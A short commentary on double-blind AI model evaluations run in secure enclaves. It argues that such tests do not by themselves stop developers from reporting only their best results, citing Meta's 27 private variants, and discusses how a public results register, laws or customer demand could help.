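A double-blind test doesn't prevent selective reporting. The two sides decide in advance who receives the result, and a contract could give the developer sole control of it or forbid the tester to publish it. Trask and colleagues begin their paper with Meta's 27 private variants, but their method wouldn't have stopped Meta from running all 27 through an enclave and announcing only the best score. Their paper also omits Gemini's scores, which shows that a double-blind test can be written up without revealing how the model did. The omission isn't a sign that Google is hiding anything, because the purpose was to show that the method works.

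The method could still make a publication rule easier to enforce. Both sides have to approve every run, so the tester knows how many variants the developer has tried this way, though not how many it has tested internally. The two sides could also approve code that sends the signed result to a public register at the same time as to them, so that neither sees the score before deciding whether to publish. The pilot didn't try this, and whoever hosts the enclave could still switch it off before the test finished, though without knowing the score.

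Even then, a developer that expects a bad score can decline to upload its model. Only a law, or customers who refuse to buy without such a test, could change that.
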